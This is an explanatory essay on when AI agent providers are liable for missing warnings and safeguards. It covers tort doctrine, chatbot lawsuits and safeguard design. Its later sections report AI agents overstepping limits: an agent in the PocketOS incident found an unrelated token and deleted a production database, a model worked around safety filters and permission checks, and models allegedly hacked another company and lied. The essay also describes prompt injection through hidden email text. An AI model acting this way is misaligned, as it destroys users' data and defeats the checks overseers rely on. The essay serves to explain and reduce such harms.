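# When AI agent providers are liable for missing warnings and safeguards

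## AI agents and the basic rules of liability

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks by taking actions through software, such as browsing, buying, running code or changing files. A chat assistant only produces answers, which a person must read and act on. An agent can therefore do damage directly, for example by deleting the wrong files or emailing the wrong client before anyone notices. Courts use liability law to decide whether the person who suffers such a loss can make someone else pay for it.

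The provider, the company that offers the agent under its own name, is an obvious target for a lawsuit. Claims against providers tend to allege that they failed to warn of a danger or left out a safeguard, meaning a feature that prevents, limits or reverses a harmful action. In the United States, judges decide these claims mostly under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, which they developed for road accidents, medical treatment and factory goods.

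### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, the same kind of system that powers a chat assistant. The model can only produce text on its own, so the provider connects it to tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a request in a set format. Different tools can list the files in a folder, delete them, or open a web page. To use a tool on somebody's account, the agent also needs credentials, such as a password or an access token. Permissions determine what the agent may do with those credentials and when a person must approve an action first.

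These parts work in a loop. The surrounding software passes the user's request to the model. The model selects a tool and writes the call, the software runs it and returns the result (say, a list of 400 files), and the model uses that result to select the next call. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or a limit stops it. No person has to read anything in between, so every later step can be based on an early mistake, such as misidentifying a shared folder as an old backup. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot can help a person draft a message, whereas an agent can in theory receive a coworker's email, work out a reply and send it.

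OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, have all of these parts. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can work around the clock. Users set goals and define what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager and a feature called Wallet lets users approve and complete purchases.

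The model is the easiest part of an agent to swap. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in November OpenAI began routing different Dots tasks to different models, some far cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Two people who give the same instruction a month apart may therefore get different models, and anyone investigating a bad deletion will first have to find out which model issued the command.

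Meta's Muse, released to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026, is built similarly. It runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software, which holds the agent and the user's data. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on the user's behalf.

Coding agents often have broader powers because they can run commands on a programmer's own computer. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* describes several levels of supervision for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Anthropic has made this the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Another mode skips nearly all checks, and the documentation recommends it only for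 isolated machines. Even in that mode, the agent needs approval to delete certain critical folders unless the user turns that protection off. The provider chooses all of these defaults, which matters when a court asks what a safer version would have looked like.

Personal agents have gained users quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Counting the people who set up an agent is a looser measure than counting those who use it. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a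 week, some weeks after the launch.

OpenAI at first limited Dots to subscribers who paid $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers on its $20 plan and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. At this scale, rare errors add up. If one agent in 10,000 made a serious mistake in a given month, 10 million agents would make 1,000 such mistakes.

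For legal purposes, an AI agent's autonomy matters more than the technology behind it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025), a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, includes both systems that work with little or no human oversight and systems that people partly supervise. By autonomy he means only that developers and deployers have not fully fixed the system's behavior in advance. He contrasts this with a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when a customer inserts a coin and presses a button. A conventional clean-up program is closer to the vending machine, since it deletes whatever is older than the date someone typed in. An agent told to "tidy up" has no such rule to apply, so neither the provider nor the user chose the particular folder it deletes.

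### The people in a dispute

Suppose Dana, a wedding planner, connects a personal agent to her cloud storage and asks it to tidy up. The agent lists her folders, finds one that nobody has opened for seven months and that looks like a duplicate, and deletes it. Dana shared that folder with Luis, a photographer, who kept his only edited copies of a client's pictures there. The deletion removes the folder for both of them.

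Dana is the user. Luis is an outsider, someone harmed by an agent he never chose to use. The provider is the company whose name is on the agent and whose terms Dana accepted. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying model. For Dots, OpenAI is both. A startup, however, can build an agent on a model it rents from another firm. Both companies then contributed to the loss, because the developer trained a model that misjudged the folder and the startup gave that model a delete tool without a confirmation step, in which the agent asks a person to approve an action before taking it.

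If Dana worked for an events firm that used the agent in its business, the firm would be the deployer, and Luis might sue it as well. A firm can become a deployer without much deliberation. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* notes that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. Whether the loss is permanent may depend on the storage company's backups.

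Something similar happened in the autumn of 2026, when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The storage service Dropbox made it possible to recover the files.

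Baude and Dana chose to use an agent, but Luis did not. Herbosch treats this difference in control as central to any liability scheme. His examples range from a driver who decides to use a self-driving car to a hospital patient who does not know that their treatment involves an AI system.

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, a shorter essay by Herbosch (2025), argues that the developer should ordinarily be held responsible for the harm because it controls training, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through its prices. Law and economics scholars call the party in this position the least cost avoider. Herbosch adds that users can also be responsible. If a doctor relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate, it makes little sense to hold the developer alone accountable. On this view, Dana's share of the blame would depend on how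 well she could have understood what the agent might do to a shared folder. The argument is less helpful for choosing between a provider and a separate model developer, since each controls part of the design.

### Negligence and defective products

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, and it is the default rule in American law. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four elements:

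- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken in its place.
- Cause: the breach brought about the harm.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Luis would therefore have to show that the provider owed him a duty of care even though it had no contract with him. He would also have to identify what a reasonable provider would have done differently, perhaps adding a confirmation step before the agent deletes anything that other people use. Courts sometimes assess this with the Learned Hand test, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Finally, Luis would need a loss that a court will compensate. Baude's files came back, so Luis could claim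 little beyond his lost time even if the provider was clearly careless.

Causation is especially hard to prove for AI systems because even a carefully built agent makes some mistakes. If the agent had asked Dana for approval, she might have spotted the error, or she might have clicked "yes" without looking. Herbosch suggests an approach from medical malpractice, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. The court multiplies the whole loss by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. Suppose Luis lost $10,000 and there is a 40 percent chance, based on the evidence, that a confirmation step would have saved the folder. He would get nothing under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard of proof, but $4,000 under the lost-chance rule. Applying this rule to AI agents is still only a scholar's proposal.

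Product liability is a separate and partly stricter body of law for companies that make or sell defective products. A plaintiff who relies on it must first persuade the court that an agent is a product, and American courts have not ruled consistently on this question. The plaintiff must then show one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan that makes one copy dangerous although the others are not. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, which makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect, or failure to warn, is a missing or inadequate instruction or warning that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

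Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, which means the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. For a design defect, the plaintiff generally has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, a test close to negligence.

Agent errors are seldom manufacturing defects. Dana's agent had the same model, tools and default settings as other customers' agents, so any of them could have made the same mistake with the same folders. Herbosch traces most wrong outputs to the way developers train AI systems and concludes that such errors usually count as design defects. He says a manufacturing claim would need something like a faulty sensor. An agent could still have a manufacturing defect if its provider designed it to ask before every deletion, but a botched update removed that step for one batch of accounts. Those customers' agents would depart from the provider's design.

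Herbosch would go further and treat poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, making the developer strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove that a safer design existed. But the same data shape every copy of the model, which normally indicates a design choice. His proposal looks strongest where the data fell short of the developer's own specification, for instance because a contractor mislabeled some of them.

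Design and warning claims remain, and a plaintiff can argue both from the same facts. Luis would say that the agent should have been designed to ask Dana first, to move the folder to a trash bin for 30 days, or to have no power to delete shared files. He would also say that the provider should have warned Dana that her agent could remove a folder for everyone who used it. A warning to Dana could have protected Luis only if it had changed what she did. Herbosch also doubts how much warnings can achieve with complex systems, whose risks are hard to explain in full even to a willing reader.

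### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

Most of the evidence on how American law will treat agents comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. In a complaint, the plaintiff's lawyers set out their version of the facts and their legal claims. They need some basis for what they write, but the defendant has not yet answered and no court has examined the evidence. If Luis alleges that the provider knew of 200 earlier deletions, his complaint does not prove that it did. Complaints are still useful for learning which legal theories lawyers consider worth the expense of a lawsuit.

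The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss. To decide it, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. If the judge denies the motion, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The provider has not lost at that point, because Luis has not yet had to prove anything. A dismissal on the legal merits can be more informative about the law than a denial, because the judge has decided that the plaintiff would lose even if the facts in the complaint were true. Judges often let the plaintiff revise the complaint and try again. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

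A verdict is a jury's decision after a trial, based on evidence that both sides could contest. It carries far more weight than a complaint in establishing what happened. But another jury may decide a similar case the other way, and the trial judge or an appeals court can reduce or overturn the award. Binding rules come from the published opinions of appeals courts, which bind only lower courts in the same jurisdiction.

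Many lawsuits end before these later stages because the parties settle. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff gives up the claim, usually for money, while the defendant typically admits no fault and often insists on confidentiality. A provider might pay Luis $50,000 to avoid a trial that would cost it $500,000 to win, so the payment is weak evidence that a court would have found the provider liable.

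## How liability for actions differs from liability for a chatbot's answers

Nearly all American precedent on harm from AI assistants comes from chatbot cases. The plaintiffs are mostly people who had a mental health crisis after long conversations with a chatbot, or the families of people who died. A lawyer for someone like Luis, who lost a folder of photographs, would still start with these cases, because judges reason from the closest earlier decisions.

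### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Much of the argument goes back to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a trial court ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The defendants moved to dismiss, but Judge Anne Conway let every claim go forward except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

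Florida allows strict product liability claims only over a "product", and the legal text its courts follow gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case she cited, a court rejected a product liability claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab the plaintiff's son. She found a closer match in *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the ride-hailing app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court had treated that app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than from any idea it expressed.

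Conway applied the same distinction. Garcia had complained about what the characters said to her son, but also about the app's features. She alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where the claims arise from ideas or expressions within it.

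Commentators have described this holding differently. Mealey's *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds, Speech Protections Don't Apply* (2025) reported that an AI chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its outputs are not protected speech. Garcia's lawyers, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the core issue as whether the underlying language model is a defective product. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is even broader. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* accurately limits the holding to defects in the app's design. Conway did not classify language models or software in general, and she declined to rule on the speech question at that stage.

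This condition still leaves room for many complaints about a chatbot's words, because plaintiffs can restate them as complaints about the app's design. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Similarly, a plaintiff could argue that an app should have had a filter for violent replies.

Conway's rulings on duty and warnings carry over to agents more easily. She held that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control, which was enough to allege a duty of care. She noted that under Florida law, failure-to-warn plaintiffs lose if they did not read the warning or already knew of the risk, but they do not have to show at the outset that they usually heed warnings. Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers was enough.

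The claim against Google also survived, on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A company that trains the model for someone else's agent could be sued on the same theory.

In January 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The founders joined the settlement, according to ABC17 News. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Goldman (2025) had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such litigation will end.

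### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims can continue. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

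In February 2026 a California judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs who requested the grouping allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and guardrails and failed to warn consumers. They also object to features that they say foster psychological dependency, such as a memory that stores intimate details and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam Raine's father opposed it.

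Despite the proceeding's name, the judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. He found the cases were complex and belonged together, and he paused them, including any challenge to the legal basis of the complaints, until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that there was little appellate authority on chatbot harm.

Some of the other suits also concern outsiders like Luis. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes two cases about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to his. In April a federal judge refused to pause the federal case for the state one, a scheduling decision that did not address liability. OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss a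 suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

One court briefly imposed a safeguard to protect a third party. A woman alleged that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Judges grant temporary orders to prevent immediate harm, so this one is weak evidence of how a damages claim would end.

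### Consumer-protection suits by states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its Attorney General filed a *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state combines consumer-protection, product liability and tort claims, including failure to warn of self-harm, violence and addiction, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Florida's requests to the court include findings that OpenAI created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care to Florida consumers, and an order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

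Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, explains that the suits rely mainly on laws that forbid a company to sell a dangerous product and then lie about it, rather than on product liability. The cases may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT. The same approach succeeded against Meta in New Mexico, where a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

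The states' October suits also cover actions, accusing OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is reviewing "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident in which one of its agents hacked another AI company. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) had already faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

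MLex (2026) reported that some observers think consumer law is a poor fit for that incident, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and not selling them. That objection would be weaker for Dots or Muse, which companies advertise to the public.

### Service or product

The distinction in *Garcia* between defects in an app and the ideas or expressions in it favors people harmed by agents. Luis's claim is about a delete tool that worked on shared files without asking for confirmation, which resembles the claim about the Lyft app that distracted a driver. A plaintiff in a chatbot case, by contrast, has to separate the harmful words from the feature that allowed them.

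In other respects, an agent looks more like a service than a chatbot does. Dana may pay for it monthly, it may run on the provider's computers, and it performs errands she could give to a human assistant. As Judge Conway pointed out, courts already disagree about how to classify online platforms. A California state court considered Facebook closer to a service. A federal court in the same state looked at the alleged defects in particular functions and found them comparable to defects in physical goods. Under the second approach, a judge could examine an agent's delete tool, spending limit and approval screen separately, without having to classify the whole agent.

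A plaintiff who fails to show that an agent is a product can often still sue for negligence, which does not require a product. The California state judge in charge of a large group of social media cases ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. Luis would point to the same missing confirmation step in either a product liability or a negligence claim.

### Protected speech

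The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to penalize speech, including through damages awarded by courts. In a filing quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared Garcia's claims to failed suits over music, films, television and video games. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the defendants had relied on analogies without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court, who had asked whether a human being still makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

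AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got this wrong. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, warns that without First Amendment protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what information AI systems may provide, and that private plaintiffs could use lawsuits to force developers to remove ideas they dislike. This is a serious concern for conversations about politics, medicine or religion. The issue was still in dispute in October 2026, when a widow argued in one of the Florida State University cases that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

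The free-speech defense is much weaker for most actions. When conduct has significant elements other than speech, courts ask whether someone is using it to convey a message. Burning a flag at a protest can pass that test, but deleting a folder during a clean-up conveys no message. A dispute about a bank transfer is about the money, even though the customer requested the transfer by writing words on a form. The same reasoning applies if a provider argues that its model issues every command as text. FIRE's worry about suppressed ideas also has little force against a rule that an agent must ask before it deletes shared files.

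Some actions are communication. If Dana's agent emailed her clients a false accusation against Luis, the provider could raise the speech defense, much as a chatbot company does. That defense might not defeat every claim. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts do not automatically reject missing-warning claims on free-speech grounds.

### Section 230

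Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for publishing content that other people supply. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim generally cannot sue the forum for publishing it. A chatbot company has trouble claiming this protection because its own model composes the answer. Judge Conway did not address Section 230 in *Garcia*, so her ruling does not indicate whether the defense would succeed.

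The closest guidance comes from social media cases, in which courts separate claims about other people's content from claims about a platform's own design or warnings. In *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), a California judge said she had let negligence claims proceed because several of the plaintiffs' theories fell outside Section 230. She also recognized that some allegations might be attempts to hold the platforms liable for users' posts. In February 2026, Judge Beth McGowen tentatively refused to dismiss California's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

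Under this approach, Section 230 should give a provider little protection against Luis's claim. The agent published nothing when it deleted his folder, and no third party wrote the command. The provider would have its strongest argument if the deletion resulted from a prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page or email for instructions. It could then argue that a stranger's content caused the harm. Luis would answer that he is suing over the agent's design, which let it delete files on a stranger's instruction. Reposting a stranger's false statement would be much closer to the publishing that Section 230 protects.

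### The human decision between answer and harm

A chatbot's answer does nothing until somebody acts on it, so the company's most natural defense is to blame that person. In *Raine*, OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Metz).

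The same difficulty arises with practical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. A court deciding what caused his injury would need to know whether he would have gone to the hospital sooner without the advice. Warnings also fit naturally here because users can consider them before acting on an answer. Ballard Spahr (2024) describes an early defamation suit in which OpenAI pointed to the statement in its terms of use that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable".

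An agent can remove this gap because it can delete the folder before anyone has read anything. Luis must still prove that a confirmation step would have saved his pictures, but he does not have to explain why a person believed bad advice. The provider would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, as OpenAI argued about the Florida State University shooting, because its own software receives each command before running it and can block it. This control also strengthens the argument for a duty of care under the reasoning in *Garcia*.

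Human decisions still matter, but they come earlier. Dana connected her storage account, chose the agent's permissions and gave a vague instruction. A confirmation step restores a human decision just before the harm. If Dana clicked "yes" on a screen that showed the folder's name and a warning that Luis would lose it too, the provider could blame her choice much as OpenAI blames Adam's. Providers therefore have both legal and safety reasons to add confirmation steps. The defense would be weaker if the screen showed only "Continue?" or if Dana had already approved 60 harmless steps that morning. It would be weaker still in a mode like Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

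### Where agents make a claim harder

The leading chatbot cases involve deaths, whereas agents often cause financial loss. This difference can affect the outcome even if a court accepts the plaintiff's theory of design. According to Mondaq, a federal court in New York dismissed claims about gambling addiction in *De Leon v. DraftKings* because New York law requires physical injury for product liability. Many states also limit recovery in negligence when the plaintiff has lost only money.

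Consumer-protection law may suit such financial losses better. The Florida statute in *Garcia* requires a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages, with no mention of bodily injury. Suppose a provider advertised that its agent always asks before spending money, and the agent then bought a $900 camera without asking. The buyer could point to a specific false statement and a measurable loss. But a plaintiff in federal court whose claim amounts to fraud must identify the statement, when and where the company made it, and how it was misleading, which would be much harder to do with a general slogan about safety.

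The user's consent is another obstacle. Sewell's mother disavowed any contract he had made with Character Technologies on the ground that he was a minor. Dana is an adult who accepted the provider's terms and granted the permissions. Under the Florida rule on warnings, a detailed notice on the permission screen could defeat her claim, either because she read it and knew the risk or because she skipped it and a better notice might have changed nothing. Luis never saw the screen or agreed to anything, so the provider could not use consent as a defense against him.

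Many agent users are businesses. If the events firm where Dana works had deployed the agent, a judge might expect the firm to test the agent on copies of files, restrict its access and keep backups. A firm is also more likely than a consumer to have negotiated a contract that says who pays for a loss, and consumer laws may not protect it. Attackers and the user's own mistakes can make it even harder to establish what caused a loss.

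### One cancellation, done both ways

Suppose Dana pays a software company $20 a month for a design program she no longer uses and $15 for a gallery plan that displays her clients' photographs online. She wants to cancel the design program.

Dana first asks a chat assistant how to cancel a plan. The assistant confuses the names of two plans and tells her to cancel the gallery plan, which is the wrong one. The company's cancellation page shows the plan's name, its price and a notice that her galleries will go offline, so she has a good chance of noticing the mistake. A useful warning would appear beside the assistant's answer and tell her to check the plan's name and end date before she clicks. The assistant could also ask which plan she means or link to the company's own instructions. If she cancels the wrong plan anyway, the provider will say that she ignored a clear page, and her complaint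 will be about the content of an answer, which raises the product and speech problems from *Garcia*.

Now suppose Dana tells an agent to "cancel that design subscription". It opens her account, selects the gallery plan by mistake and clicks through the same cancellation page. The software company wrote its notice for a human customer, but only the agent processed it. Dana learns of the mistake when a client asks where the wedding pictures have gone.

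A notice at sign-up that "agents can make mistakes" would have done little for her, because it could not identify the mistake that was about to happen. She needed a warning just before the agent cancelled the plan, with the plan's name, its price and the number of galleries that would disappear. Such a warning is useful only if the agent pauses for a response, so in practice it is a confirmation step. The provider could also make the agent stop and ask whenever two subscriptions match a request, or have it schedule the cancellation for the end of the billing period instead of the same day.

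Dana could base this second claim on the missing pause, without relying on anything the agent wrote. Her argument about design would be stronger than in the chat version, but her direct loss might be one $15 payment and an afternoon of repairs. If the software company keeps canceled galleries for 30 days, the agent could prevent most of the damage by immediately sending her a message with a link to restore the plan.

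## How agents cause harm and which safeguards reduce it

An agent can cause harm by misreading an instruction, for example by canceling the wrong plan. Agents also cause harm when they have more permissions than they need, take actions that nobody can undo, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or keep going after they meet an obstacle. One accident can involve several of these problems, so more than one safeguard could have prevented it, and those safeguards are sometimes in different companies' products.

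### Routes to harm

Users tend to give agents short instructions, and the model has to fill in the rest. If Dana's agent is asked to "tidy up", it has to work out whether an old folder is clutter or an archive. An agent can also be wrong about where it is working. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a developer's live database with a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. A confirmation step that displayed the database's name might have exposed the error. Separate passwords for the test and live databases would have been more reliable, because the command would have failed even if nobody was watching.

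Excessive permissions make such errors more harmful. Dana's agent needs to list her files and perhaps move them, but it does not need permission to delete a folder that Luis also uses. The extra permission does no harm until the agent makes a mistake or an attacker exploits it, and narrower permissions would then limit the loss.

Some actions are much harder to undo than others. Dana can take a file out of the trash, but she cannot recall an email that a client has already read. Agents also work so fast that a person may have no time to interrupt. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A trash folder or a delay before permanent deletion gives people time to discover such mistakes.

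Prompt injection requires an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and sends the messages to the attacker. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed data to this kind of attack without any action by the user. A filter can catch the planted text. If the filter misses it, preventing the agent from sending email to new addresses would still stop the attack.

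An agent's persistence is useful, but it can cause harm when an obstacle is there for a reason. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in his software, then leaving his computer. When he returned, the agent was opening browser windows, although he had not told it to use a browser and did not think it could control one. This did no damage, but the same tendency is dangerous when an agent encounters a locked account and uses somebody else's password to get around it.

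Training can encourage this behavior. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the habit spread to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from future training runs. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to try to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. A provider can reduce the danger by making the agent stop and report when a system denies it access, and by keeping unrelated credentials where the agent cannot find them.

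### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one those companies relied on. PocketOS's founder published his account the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data.

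Crane's account and a post on bubbles.town give this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. A rule to stop and report credential problems would have ended the incident here.
2. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of cloud storage. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token would have been out of reach if the agent could open only the files it needed.
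3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but the token also had the power to delete production volumes. Railway would have rejected the command if the token had worked only for domains, or only in staging.
4. Railway carried out the deletion after a single command, with no confirmation step. A request for approval that named the production volume would have given someone at PocketOS a chance to refuse.
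5. The volume's backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. A waiting period before permanent deletion, or a recent backup stored elsewhere, would have limited the loss to a short outage.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Crane and the hosting company later said the data had been restored, so the lasting damage was smaller than it appeared from the first headlines.

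The agent's reason for deleting the volume is the weakest part of this account, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behavior that does not match what caused it. Crane writes in the post's subtitle that the agent "confessed in writing", and techyes.pages.dev's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* (2026) recommends caution because some details come from the chatbot's own explanation. Railway's records could confirm which token the agent used and which command it sent.

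Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He also pointed out that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. His emphasis fits the sequence of events. A better model might have stopped at the mismatch, but a restricted token, a confirmation step and a separate backup would have worked with any model. Cursor, Railway and PocketOS each controlled only some of these protections.

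### Narrow permissions, isolation and spending limits

Narrow permissions give an agent only the powers its task requires, and the service that holds the data enforces them. If Dana's storage company issues a token that lets the agent read and move files but not delete them, the company's system will refuse a delete command whether the agent misread her request, followed a planted instruction or improvised. Permissions can also expire after an hour or cover a single folder.

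Narrow permissions can be inconvenient. Dana may have to grant access again for each new job, and an agent that lacks a permission halfway through a task will stop and wait. A provider can also request only the permissions that other companies offer, so if a storage service offers only full access, the agent gets full access or none. Narrow permissions also don't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs. An agent that needs permission to delete duplicate files can use the same permission to delete the wrong file. And as PocketOS learned, restricting the agent's own credentials does little if the agent can read a file that contains a more powerful token.

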